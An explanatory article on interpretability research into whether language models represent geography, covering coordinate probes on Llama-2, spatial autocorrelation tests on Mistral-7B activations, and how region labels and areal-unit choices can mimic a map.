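# Separating genuine world maps from spatial confounds in language model representations

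## How a map is read out of a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. The models discussed here were trained only on text, yet researchers can estimate roughly where a city lies on Earth from the numbers such a network computes when it processes the city's name. Some researchers conclude that the network holds a map of the world. Others reply that neighbouring places also share a country, a language, spelling habits and much else, and that a network could learn all of this from text without arranging places in anything like a map. The dispute belongs to interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, and is a test case for the wider question of whether training on text produces a mass of correlations or a model of the things the text describes.

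In the founding study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map from Llama-2, a family of models Meta released openly that year. Nearly all later work reuses their place names, their method or both.

### From a name to a list of numbers

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector at every token position by mixing in information from earlier positions (attention) and by transforming each vector separately. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation. In the Llama-2 models, an activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on model size.

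Most place names span several tokens, so a researcher has to choose which token's vector to read. Gurnee and Tegmark used the last token of the name. These models process text from left to right, so the vector at "Los" is computed without any information about "Angeles", and only the vector at the last token can draw on the whole name. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, re-ran the experiment on the same places and found that in Pythia, another family of open models, 97% of the names had more than one token, with a median of three. At the input to the network, the last token's vector therefore usually encodes only a fragment of the name, and later layers have to combine the fragments to represent the place.

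### The probe and its score

A probe is a simple model that predicts some property from activations. Suppose there are *n* place names and each activation has *d* numbers. Stacking the activations gives a matrix *A* with *n* rows and *d* columns, and stacking the true latitudes and longitudes gives a matrix *Y* with *n* rows and two columns. The probe is a matrix of weights *W* that should bring *AW* close to *Y*. Ridge regression, the usual choice, picks the weights

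$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y .$$

The term before the plus sign is the squared prediction error. The term after it penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, a regression with thousands of weights per coordinate could fit chance patterns in the names in the training data. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which in effect predicts each training place from a fit to all the others, and kept the λ with the smallest error. The language model stays frozen, and each layer gets its own probe, which predicts latitude as a weighted sum of the numbers in one activation.

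Since a probe this large can still memorise, only its performance on unfamiliar places counts. According to *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024), which follows the original procedure, the split reserves 20% of the places for testing. The measure of success is R², the share of the variance of the true coordinates that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2} .$$

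R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the mean coordinate, and negative for anything worse than that. Its denominator is the variance of the true coordinates, which is so large on a world scale that a high R² can still leave large errors. An R² of 0.91, for example, leaves a typical error of about 30% of the spread of the coordinates. When Barenholtz converted the errors to distances for a probe on Llama-2-7B with an R² of about 0.9, the median error was 758 kilometres, about the distance from London to Zurich.

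An error of 500 kilometres also matters far more on the American East Coast than in Siberia. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore added a second measure, the proximity error, which is the fraction of all predicted points that lie closer to a place's true location than the place's own predicted point does. Random guessing gives 0.5. For their largest model, the average was 0.071 on the world data, 0.121 on the United States and 0.262 on New York.

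### The places and the results

The world dataset has 39,585 names of towns, natural features and structures. It comes from DBpedia, a database built on Wikipedia, and excludes places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020. The United States dataset has 29,997 names, including counties, postal codes and colleges. The New York dataset has 19,838 names of schools, churches, stations, housing projects and similar places, taken from a city register. For the New York dataset, Gurnee and Tegmark kept all buildings of one complex on the same side of the train-test split, so that a probe could not score well on a building because it had trained on others in the same complex.

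They also list defects in the world data. It draws on the English Wikipedia and so leans towards English-speaking countries, and it includes far more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country. About a quarter of the names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The two researchers changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token, which the probe uses, would not be the name of a state. The state name still appears earlier in the string, though, and attention can carry information from it to the last token.

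The scores below come from a layer 60% of the way through each model. The nonlinear probe is a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

| Model | Probe | World | United States | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| | nonlinear | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| | nonlinear | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
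| | nonlinear | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

Larger models do better on every dataset. The nonlinear probe never beats the linear one by more than 0.02, and on New York it does worse. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the coordinates lie along straight directions in activation space, or can at least be recovered as if they did. Scores are lowest on New York, which they attributed to most of its entries being obscure. They saw some promise in the rise from 0.237 to 0.359 between the two larger models, and suggested that big enough models might eventually form detailed maps of single cities.

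The published version of the study also covers Pythia. When Barenholtz repeated the world experiment, Pythia-2.8B scored 0.74 and Llama-2-7B scored 0.87. The Llama score is within 0.01 of the original figure.

Accuracy climbs over the first half of the layers and then levels off. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports a similar pattern in DeBERTa-v2, an older model of a different design, where the probe's accuracy levelled off at around layer 12 of 24. Some of the location information is present before the network does any processing. The original probes began at layer 1, but Barenholtz added layer 0, the last token's initial vector, and found that in Llama-2-7B it already gives an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. Both rise to 0.88 by layer 24 of 32.

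Asking the 70B model for a place's latitude and longitude, or adding that the place is in New York, made little or no difference to the probe's score. Putting ten random tokens before the place's name lowered the score noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it less.

### Three meanings of "world map"

Reports of these results tend to treat three different claims as one, even though there can be excellent evidence for one claim and none for another.

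The weakest claim is decodability, meaning that a probe can predict coordinates from activations. The scores above establish this, at least for the world and the United States.

A stronger claim is that the model's own geometry lays places out correctly, with neighbours close together and distant places far apart. Decodability does not imply this, as Gurnee and Tegmark themselves point out with a thought experiment. Suppose a model has one direction in activation space for each country, all at right angles to one another, and the activation of any place is the unit vector for its country. For a country with *m* training places, ridge regression then learns a weight row equal to the average coordinates of those places multiplied by *m*/(*m* + λ), which is close to 1 when the country has many places. The probe therefore puts every town near the centre of its country and earns a high R², because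 countries lie much further apart than towns within them. Yet in the model's activation space, France is exactly as far from Belgium as from Fiji. The probe learned the arrangement of the countries from the coordinates it was trained on.

Evidence for layout has to come from the activations, with less reliance on true coordinates. One approach uses principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on only the largest components and found that recovering the order of places along each coordinate took far fewer components than recovering accurate positions. They concluded that relative position is among the model's prominent features and that the probe's extra weights are needed to convert the model's coordinates into degrees. These probes were still trained on true coordinates. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in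 *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, instead computed the leading components for the 48 contiguous US states without using true coordinates, and found that the values change gradually across the map. This is better evidence of layout, although they attribute the pattern to how often the names of nearby places occur together in text.

The third claim is that the model uses the map. A layer may contain a correct arrangement of places that no later layer uses, in which case the arrangement does not affect the model's answers. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) include use among their conditions for what they call a causal world model. They also require that a world model be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could produce it directly from the input data. They argue that word co-occurrence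 counts already contain a rough linear model of geography, so more work is needed to show that the Llama-2 result meets this condition.

A language model has a world map in the strict sense if its internal arrangement of places reflects their real positions, beyond what region membership and text cues explain, and if the model uses that arrangement. A high R² on a random test set does not directly measure either condition.

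### Caveats and objections

Gurnee and Tegmark raised much of this in the original paper. They wrote that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the information, and that a probe might be combining simpler features that the model actually uses. They tried to address the first worry with experiments on individual neurons and the second by holding out whole countries. They called the hold-out result weak evidence, since a hierarchy of region features that ignores national borders could still explain it. They also wrote that they "conjecture, but do not show" that these representations feed a fuller model of the world, which the network uses to reason. Their 2023 abstract was bolder than these caveats and used the phrase "literal world models". In the version presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), they changed this to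 "basic ingredients of a world model" and added that further investigation was needed.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quickly objected to the bolder wording in 2023. He had little doubt about the results, but argued that correlating with space does not make something a representation of space. He pointed to the many North American cities that the published figure had placed in the middle of the Atlantic. He also thought the finding was not new. Researchers had been recovering rough geography from word statistics since at least 2009, and *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had already fitted linear probes for coordinates to small language models. Marcus also passed on a test from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, which was to take a city that the probe had put in the ocean and ask the model how far it is from a correctly placed city. Davis strongly expected that the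 answer would not match the distance between the probe's positions, which would mean the model does not use those positions.

The cities that the probe places in the Atlantic are weaker evidence against a map than they look. When an activation fits both North America and Europe, a regression that minimises squared error tends to predict a point between them. The misplaced points may therefore reflect uncertainty in the activation or a limit of the linear probe, rather than positions that the model assigns to the cities. Davis's complaint that the supposed map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees that never closes on itself is weak for a similar reason, since the researchers chose that scale as the target. The main objection remains that a probe detects correlation with location, and many things besides a map correlate with location.

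Of the rival explanations, five are serious. Activations may encode region labels, such as the country or state, and no finer location. Spelling can indicate a region, as "-shire" does in England. Marcus had word associations in mind, since Dallas and Austin appear in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes. Population and name frequency also differ by region, so an activation that encodes only a place's size or how often it is mentioned would carry some information about its location. The last explanation is shared smoothness over space. Two quantities that both change gradually across the globe will often correlate even when they are unrelated, and geographers have long used a statistic called Moran's I to measure how similar neighbours are.

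The scores from the founding 2023 study have been replicated, but later re-analyses compared them with new baselines. Barenholtz tested a predictor that is given each place's true country and returns the average coordinates of that country's training places. It scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, above the largest Llama-2 model's 0.911. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates from the letter sequences of the place names, without a language model. This method scored 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States, well below the probes. For New York it scored 0.33 (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37), and the best published score there, 0.359, falls within that interval.

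## Measuring whether nearby places have similar activations

Because a probe is trained on true coordinates, it can produce an arrangement of places that the activations themselves lack. Researchers can use spatial statistics to look for geographic patterns without training anything. They take the same component of each place name's activation vector, plot it at the place's true location, and check whether neighbouring places have similar values.

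Nearby places tend to have similar values for most quantities, including house prices, rainfall and the use of many dialect words. This tendency is called spatial autocorrelation. In 1970 the geographer Waldo Tobler published what geographers now call the first law of geography, that all things are related, but "near things are more related than distant things". If a language model's activations are also spatially autocorrelated, a map inside the model is one possible reason among several.

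### How Moran's I works

The standard measure of spatial autocorrelation goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Patrick Moran. For *n* places with values *x*₁ to *xₙ* and mean *x̄*,

$$I = \frac{n}{W} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2} .$$

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is positive if places *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. No place is its own neighbour. *W* is the sum of all the weights. *I* is the average product of neighbouring places' deviations from the mean, divided by the variance of the values. The product is positive when both values are on the same side of the mean and negative when they are on opposite sides. *I* behaves much like a correlation between the value at each place and the values around it, and it usually falls between −1 and 1.

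For example, four towns along a road might have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, with only adjacent towns counted as neighbours. The deviations from the mean are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the products for the three neighbouring pairs are 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the double sum is 2.5 and *W* is 6. The squared deviations add up to 5, which gives *I* = (4/6) × (2.5/5) = 0.33. If the same values are in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, every neighbouring pair has one value above the mean and one below it, and *I* is −1.

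The analyst must decide which places count as neighbours. Nguyen and Eisenstein (2016), in *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation*, describe three options: give every pair closer than some cutoff distance a weight of 1, count only each place's *k* nearest places, or let the weight decline smoothly with distance. For zones such as countries, analysts often use a shared border. Many analysts also divide each place's weights by their sum, so that a place with thirty neighbours has no more influence than a place with three. This makes *W* equal to *n*. Anselin (2020) shows in *Global Spatial Autocorrelation (1)*, a guide to spatial analysis software, that *I* is then the slope of the line that best predicts the average of a place's neighbours from the place's own value.

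Without any spatial pattern, *I* averages −1/(*n* − 1), because deviations from a mean sum to zero. If one place lies above the mean, the others must on average lie a little below it, so the product of the deviations of two places chosen at random averages −Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²/[*n*(*n* − 1)]. Substituting this average for every neighbouring pair in the formula gives −1/(*n* − 1). This is −0.33 for the four towns and practically zero for several thousand places.

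A permutation test checks whether chance could have produced an observed *I*. The analyst shuffles the values among the places, recomputes *I*, and repeats this *M* times. If *R* of the shuffled datasets have an *I* at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (*R* + 1)/(*M* + 1). Anselin's example uses 205 house sales in Cleveland, for which *I* is 0.282 and the expected value is −0.0049. None of 999 shuffles produced an *I* that high, so p is 0.001, the smallest value that 999 shuffles can give. Because shuffling removes every spatial pattern, a significant *I* shows only that the values are related to location in some way. Stricter tests compare the data with patterns that are just as smooth.

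One number for a whole dataset can hide large differences within it. When Anselin selected 51 of the sales from one corner of the Cleveland map, their *I* was 0.02, while the remaining sales had an *I* of 0.280. A local version of the statistic gives each place its own score. In the form used by Klemmer and Neill (2020), in *Auxiliary-task learning for geographic data with autoregressive embeddings*, it is

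$$I_i = (n-1)\,\frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2} \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,(x_j - \bar{x}) .$$

A positive score means that a place and its neighbours all have high values or all have low values. A negative score marks an outlier, such as a high value among low ones. Analysts test each score for significance and map the places with significant scores as clusters. Klemmer and Neill point out that the score captures dependence only at the scale of the chosen neighbours, so it can miss patterns over longer distances.

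### Neurons with a spatial pattern

In *Geospatial mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) applied these tools to a language model's activations. They considered linear probes too limited to capture geographical relationships and instead used a null hypothesis from spatial analysis. Under this hypothesis, the model encodes places without regard to their location, so the activations for a place name should not correlate with those for neighbouring place names.

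They expected to reject this hypothesis for a reason that does not require the model to have a map. For example, the Wikipedia articles on Loughborough and Market Harborough, two towns in the English Midlands, both have "market town" in the first paragraph and "Leicester" in the second. A model that learns to predict such words is likely to process the two names in similar ways.

The place names came from GeoNames, a free gazetteer. There were 6,294 in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Pennsylvania. Many names are ambiguous. Italy has 77 places called San Lorenzo, and there is a Liverpool in New York State as well as in England. De Sabbata and colleagues therefore added a region to every name: England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland for UK names, the province for Italian names and the state for American names. As a result, the names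 of places in the same region share some text.

De Sabbata and colleagues gave each of these prompts to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and recorded activations at layers 7, 15 and 31, counting from zero, to represent early, middle and late processing. They averaged the vectors of all tokens in the prompt, including those of the region, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had read only the last token of a name. The averaged vector has 4,096 numbers for each place and layer. They call each position in this vector a neuron, so the three layers have 12,288 neurons in total, and each neuron yields a map with one value per place.

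A neuron passed their test if its *I* was at least 0.3 and its p-value was below 0.01. Of the 12,288 neurons, 1,841 (14.98%) passed. *I* was calculated separately for each of the three areas to see whether at least one had a pattern, so a neuron apparently did not need to pass in all three. The percentage is also a poor measure of how much of the model deals with geography, because neurons in one layer can carry overlapping information, and a single regional distinction spread over hundreds of neurons would raise *I* for all of them.

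The maps of individual neurons are more informative than the count. The neuron with the second-highest *I* at layer 7 has high values for the state of New York and for Northern Ireland, both of which the prompts named. In Italy its values rise gradually from north to south, although no prompt mentioned northern or southern Italy. One neuron at layer 15 has almost the same pattern, and another has high values in East Anglia and the East Midlands and distinguishes some large cities from their surroundings. At layer 31, the last, the neuron with the highest *I* separates New York from Pennsylvania and Northern Ireland from Great Britain, while its values in Italy form a patchwork.

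De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that the gradient in Italy may reflect broader regions or locations that the model associates with the names of towns and provinces. This is their best evidence for something like a map, since the province names contain no explicit north-south order. But the gradient runs along only one axis of one country, and a neuron that tracked income, or any other property that changes steadily from Milan to Palermo, would show the same pattern.

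### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The same neuron could have high values for New York and Northern Ireland, which have little in common. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one to separate the concepts again. Its encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. Its decoder is trained to rebuild the original activation from the nonzero features. Because only a limited number of features can be active for any one input, training pushes each feature towards a single recurring pattern, ideally one that a person can name.

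De Sabbata and colleagues trained theirs on the layer-15 activations of all their place names. It expanded the 4,096 numbers to 32,768 features and kept at most the *k* largest for each name. They tried four values of *k* from 1,024 to 8,192 and chose 2,048 based on training loss. They then computed Moran's I for each feature, as they had for the neurons.

Only 67 of the 32,768 features, or 0.2%, met the same two criteria, but 99.53% of the features were zero for every place name. The 67 make up more than 40% of the roughly 154 features that were ever active. De Sabbata and colleagues read the low figure as a sign that geographic information in the model is sparse and diffuse, but the inactive features suggest a simpler explanation. Because only about 154 features were ever active, the limit of 2,048 active features per name had no effect, and the finished autoencoder was not choosing among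 competing features as the method intends. It also had more features than the dataset had names, 32,768 against 20,343. De Sabbata and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that the decomposition needs more work.

The features they show do look cleaner than the neurons. One activates strongly for places in Wales, which the prompts named. Another activates strongly for places throughout southern Italy and weakly for those in the rest of Italy, the United Kingdom and the four American states. The prompts never contained the phrase "southern Italy", so the feature must group the names of southern towns or provinces. It could group them by location or by anything else that distinguishes southern names in text.

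A third feature is high in north-eastern Italy, especially around Venice, and in north-western England, especially around Liverpool. De Sabbata and colleagues considered whether a shared history as ports and industrial areas might explain this, but Genoa has a similar history and a low value. They concluded that the feature is probably polysemantic, like the neurons it came from. The fourth is high in New York City, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, London, Manchester and Milan. They interpret it as the concept of a city, but it may equally reflect population.

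These last two features fit poorly with a simple map, because Venice and Liverpool are about 1,500 kilometres apart and London and New York are on different continents. Features like these may well carry information about places, but their values do not indicate where a place is on a map.

### Why neighbours may be alike

The 1,841 neurons are enough to reject the null hypothesis that Mistral-7B's activations for these prompts are arranged without regard to space. In about one neuron in seven, neighbouring places have clearly similar values. The test cannot identify the cause, because each of the rival explanations, from region labels to population, would produce a positive *I* even in a model with no map.

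A high *I* reveals little about layout. Suppose a neuron's value is 1 for half of all places and 0 for the other half, with a single boundary between the halves, and 2% of neighbouring pairs straddle that boundary. The product of the deviations is 0.25 for 98% of pairs and −0.25 for the other 2%, so the average is 0.24. Dividing by the variance, 0.25, gives an *I* of 0.96. This neuron only labels a region. A neuron whose values climb steadily from one coast to the other could serve as one axis of a map, but its *I* is also close to 1.

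With short-range weights, Moran's I also does not compare places that are far apart. Gurnee and Tegmark's hypothetical model with one direction per country would therefore pass the test, because most towns have neighbours in their own country.

The spatial pattern of an autoencoder's features is also weak evidence, because it need not come from a learned set of concepts. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied vectors that other models had computed from satellite images. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with one whose decoder they froze at random values, so that only the encoder could learn. Features from the ordinary autoencoders varied over shorter distances than the original vectors did, and each matched fewer known concepts, such as types of land cover. Features from the frozen one shared both properties, so Benson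 and colleagues attribute these properties to sparsity. Training the decoder did help rebuild the original vectors. On one of the two datasets, the ordinary autoencoders left an eighth as much variance unexplained as the frozen one.

The language-model study has no baseline of this kind. Repeating the analysis on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights could provide one. Any autocorrelation that remained would come from the wording of the prompts, not from anything the model had learned about places. De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues wrote in their later study, *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026), that probing and sparse autoencoders can provide only preliminary evidence, and they turned to experiments that alter the activations.

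### Weights, missed patterns and chance findings

The value of *I* depends on the choice of neighbours, and De Sabbata and colleagues do not state in the text which weights they used, though their code is public. This makes their threshold of 0.3 hard to interpret. In *Using Moran's I for assessing residual spatial autocorrelation in machine learning models*, Nowosad, Meyer and Schmidinger (2026) simulated data with known spatial patterns and varied the weights, sample size and sampling method. They advise researchers to always report the weights, to avoid sparse or clustered samples, and generally not to compare values of *I* between studies. They applied the statistic to prediction errors, but their advice holds more widely. Towns are nearly always a clustered sample, so an *I* of 0.3 may not mean the same thing for towns in Italy as for towns in Pennsylvania.

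Being free to choose the weights also makes false positives more likely. Nguyen and Eisenstein generated random data with no geographic pattern and then picked whichever distance cutoff gave the most significant result. The false positive rate, which should have been 5%, rose to as much as 14.3%. They also re-analysed a dataset on word use in letters to newspapers from 206 American cities. After correction for the number of tests, 3 of 40 words had a significant regional pattern with a cutoff of 500 miles, but none did when the cutoff was the median distance between cities. They conclude that analysts must fix the weights before running any test.

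The statistic can also miss spatial patterns. It effectively tests whether a place's value rises linearly with the values around it, so it can be near zero when the dependence takes another form. For example, if a feature is high for single cities and low for the villages around them, *I* would be close to zero or negative, however strongly the feature was related to geography.

Nguyen and Eisenstein's alternative is a kernel test, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It uses two tables with a row and a column for every observation. One, *K*ₓ, records how similar each pair is in value, and the other, *K*ᵧ, how close each pair is in space. The statistic is

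$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_x H K_y H),$$

where *H* is a matrix that subtracts averages from the tables, and tr, the trace, in effect multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The score is high when pairs that are close in space also tend to be similar in value. With suitable measures of similarity and enough data, the test will detect any form of dependence between value and location.

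Nguyen and Eisenstein tested 15 pairs of competing words, spellings and constructions in Dutch tweets. They found a significant geographic pattern in 11 of them with HSIC, but in only 5 with Moran's I. Moran's I missed *houdoe*, a word for "bye" that linguists know to be typical of the southern province of North Brabant. These data recorded only which of two forms a tweet contained. In simulations with continuous values, which are closer to activations, Moran's I did well and was often the most sensitive method. Using Moran's I therefore probably did not make the count of 1,841 neurons a severe underestimate.

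Running thousands of tests creates the opposite risk, that some results will look significant by chance. For example, *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) applies Moran's *I* to three measures of attitudes across European countries. One measure has an *I* of 0.347 and a p-value of 0.036, which looks significant. Correcting for three tests raises the p-value to 0.054 by one method and 0.108 by a stricter one, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

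De Sabbata and colleagues ran far more tests, almost 37,000, because they tested 12,288 neurons in each of three areas. If none of the neurons had a spatial pattern, about 370 of these tests would give a p-value below 0.01. Requiring *I* to reach 0.3 removes nearly all of these false positives, because shuffled values of *I* have a standard deviation below 0.01 when there are thousands of places with, say, eight neighbours each.

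The local clusters are less secure. Each cluster map tests 20,343 places at the 0.01 level, so about 200 would pass on a map of pure noise. De Sabbata and colleagues mention no correction for this, so small clusters might be accidents of multiple testing, though large, coherent blocks such as southern Italy are not. They also computed the local scores for the three areas together, so each value counts as high or low relative to the mean of all three. A neuron that only distinguishes Italian prompts from English ones could therefore fill most of Italy with a single cluster.

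HSIC accepts whole vectors as well as single numbers, so one test could cover all 4,096 neurons of a layer, without the need to choose a threshold for Moran's *I*. A positive result would still not show whether neighbouring places have similar activations because of where they are or because of what people write about them.

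## Region labels and the choice of areal unit

A shared region label is the simplest way for neighbouring places to have similar activations without a map. Suppose a model represents only that Dallas and Austin are in Texas, not where in Texas they are. The two names will still have similar activations, Moran's I will be positive, and a probe can learn to place both cities in the middle of Texas. The strength of the effect depends on the number of regions, their size and where their borders run. Geographers have studied this dependence since the 1930s, mostly in census data, and much of what they found also applies to language models.

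### The modifiable areal unit problem

An areal unit is a zone by which researchers label, group or average their data, such as a province, a census tract or a country. Most zones exist for administrative convenience, and a government or a researcher could redraw them. Altaweel, in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem and GIS*, quotes the geographer Stan Openshaw, who in 1984 called them "arbitrary, modifiable, and subject to the whims and fancies" of whoever does the study. The modifiable areal unit problem is that a statistic can change when the zones change, and an analyst with only one set of zones then cannot tell whether a pattern comes from the data or from the borders.

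Gehlke and Biehl noticed part of the modifiable areal unit problem in 1934, when they found that correlations between census variables tended to be higher for larger areas. According to Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, the name dates from 1979, when Openshaw and Taylor systematically measured how correlations vary with the boundaries. They used the 99 counties of Iowa, where the Republican share of the vote had a correlation of 0.35 with the share of elderly residents. When they merged the counties into larger zones in thousands of different ways, the correlation changed with the zoning, even though the underlying data stayed the same.

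The problem has two parts. The scale effect comes from changing the number of zones, as when an analyst moves from counties to states. The zoning effect comes from redrawing the borders while keeping the number of zones fixed. Mennis (2019), in *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, illustrates the zoning effect with ten points on a square map. One division into four zones puts 2, 2, 3 and 3 points in them, which looks nearly even. Another puts 4, 4, 2 and 0 points in them, which looks like clustering. Openshaw thought the zoning effect could be the larger of the two.

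The modifiable areal unit problem also affects Moran's I, which usually moves towards zero as zones get larger. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) simulated this in *Uncertainty in the effects of the modifiable areal unit problem*. They merged a grid of 1,024 squares into fewer zones at ten levels, from 896 zones down to 16, with 1,000 random sets of zones at each level. They repeated this for nine patterns, from extremely smooth to sharply alternating. The mean hardly changed unless the original pattern was extremely smooth. For most patterns the variance fell steeply, because merging squares cancels out the differences between them. The change in Moran's I depended heavily on how smooth the pattern was before merging, so no single correction for zone size will suit every neuron.

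### Robinson's ecological fallacy

Correlations between two quantities usually grow when analysts merge zones. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) demonstrated this with the 1930 United States census. Across 97 million people aged ten and over, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. It rose to 0.773 when Robinson used percentages for the 48 states instead of data on individuals, and to 0.946 with percentages for the nine larger census divisions.

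For foreign birth and illiteracy, even the sign of the correlation changed. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country, and the correlation between individuals was 0.118. But states with many immigrants tended to have low illiteracy overall, so the correlation between states was −0.526. Between divisions it was −0.619. Inferring the characteristics of individuals from those of their group is called the ecological fallacy.

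Robinson also gave an equation that connects these correlations. Solved for the individual correlation *r*, it is

$$r = \eta_x \eta_y \, r_b + \sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}\; r_w .$$

Here *r*_b is the correlation between area averages, weighted by population, and *r*_w is the average correlation within areas. η²ₓ and η²ᵧ are the shares of each quantity's variance that lie between areas. If both shares are close to 1, *r* will be close to *r*_b whatever the value of *r*_w.

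Coordinates on a world scale are an extreme case of this. In Barenholtz's test data, 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude lies between countries. If a probe's predicted latitudes divide in the same proportion, the equation gives the between-country correlation a weight of 0.96 and the within-country correlation a weight of 0.04. Suppose the probe's predictions at first bear no relation to where towns lie within their countries. Raising the within-country correlation from 0 to 1 would then add only 0.04 to the overall correlation.

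### Where regions enter studies of language models

Region labels reach the model most directly through the text of the prompt. De Sabbata and colleagues put a region into every prompt, in the form "[placename], [province]" for Italy, and some names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset also include a state or province.

Averaging over tokens can then give the region's name a large influence. Suppose a town's name takes up three tokens, and the comma and the region's name that follow take up another three. Half of the vectors in the average then come from text that is identical for every place in the region. These vectors are likely to be similar across towns, though not identical, because attention mixes in information from the town's name.

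Some studies treat whole regions as single points, as Karkada and colleagues did with the 48 contiguous US states. Their result concerns the order of the states. Concluding from it that the model also arranges the towns within each state would be an ecological fallacy.

Countries also matter for scoring when the data consist of individual places. Barenholtz replaced each prediction of the Llama-2-7B probe with the average prediction for the place's true country. This discards every predicted difference between places in the same country, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude, because averaging removed more error than it introduced. A researcher who looked only at R² might think that the cruder predictions were the better map.

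### A grid of sixteen places

An invented example shows how much of Moran's *I* can come from a label alone. Sixteen places form a 4×4 grid, divided into four provinces of 2×2 places each. Places next to each other in a row or column count as neighbours, which makes 24 neighbouring pairs. A neuron outputs only a code for the province, +1 in two provinces and −1 in the other two. Since the values have mean 0 and variance 1, *I* is the product of the two values in each pair, averaged over the 24 pairs.

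Sixteen pairs lie inside a province and have a product of 1. The other eight straddle a border. If provinces with equal codes are diagonally opposite, all eight have a product of −1, and *I* = (16 − 8)/24 = 0.33. In every other arrangement, four of the eight products are 1 and four are −1, so *I* = 16/24 = 0.67. Two of the six assignments of codes are diagonal, so the average *I* is 0.56. The neuron looks strongly spatial even though the codes are arbitrary and contain no information about which provinces are next to each other.

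Now suppose the government redraws the provinces as four columns of four places. Twelve pairs then straddle a border instead of eight, and the average *I* drops to 0.33. This drop is purely a zoning effect, because the number and size of the provinces stay the same.

| Provinces | Arrangement of codes | Assignments | *I* over 16 places | *I* over 4 province averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 blocks | equal codes diagonal | 2 | 0.33 | −1 |
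| 2×2 blocks | equal codes adjacent | 4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| columns | + + − − | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| columns | + − − + | 2 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| columns | + − + − | 2 | 0 | −1 |

An analyst could also average the neuron's values by province and compute *I* from the four averages. In the diagonal case this gives −1, because every province differs from both of its neighbours. Computed from the individual places, *I* for the same neuron is 0.33. Over all six assignments, the province-level *I* averages −0.33 for both blocks and columns. This equals −1/(*n* − 1) for four units, the expected value when there is no spatial pattern. All of the positive autocorrelation among the sixteen places came from giving the places in each province the same code.

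The effect is larger with realistic numbers of places. The Italian data of De Sabbata and colleagues contain 9,959 places in a little over a hundred provinces. A 100×100 grid divided into a hundred provinces of 10×10 places roughly matches this. About 91% of the grid's neighbouring pairs lie inside a province, and a neuron with random province codes has an average *I* of 0.91. The study counted neurons as spatial if their *I* was 0.3 or higher.

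### Controls for region names in prompts

The usual permutation test does not solve this problem, because it shuffles values between places and so breaks up the provinces. On the small grid, there are 12,870 ways to arrange eight values of +1 and eight of −1. Only the four that split the grid into two straight halves reach an *I* of 0.67. A neuron that only repeats a province code could therefore pass the test with a p-value of 0.0003.

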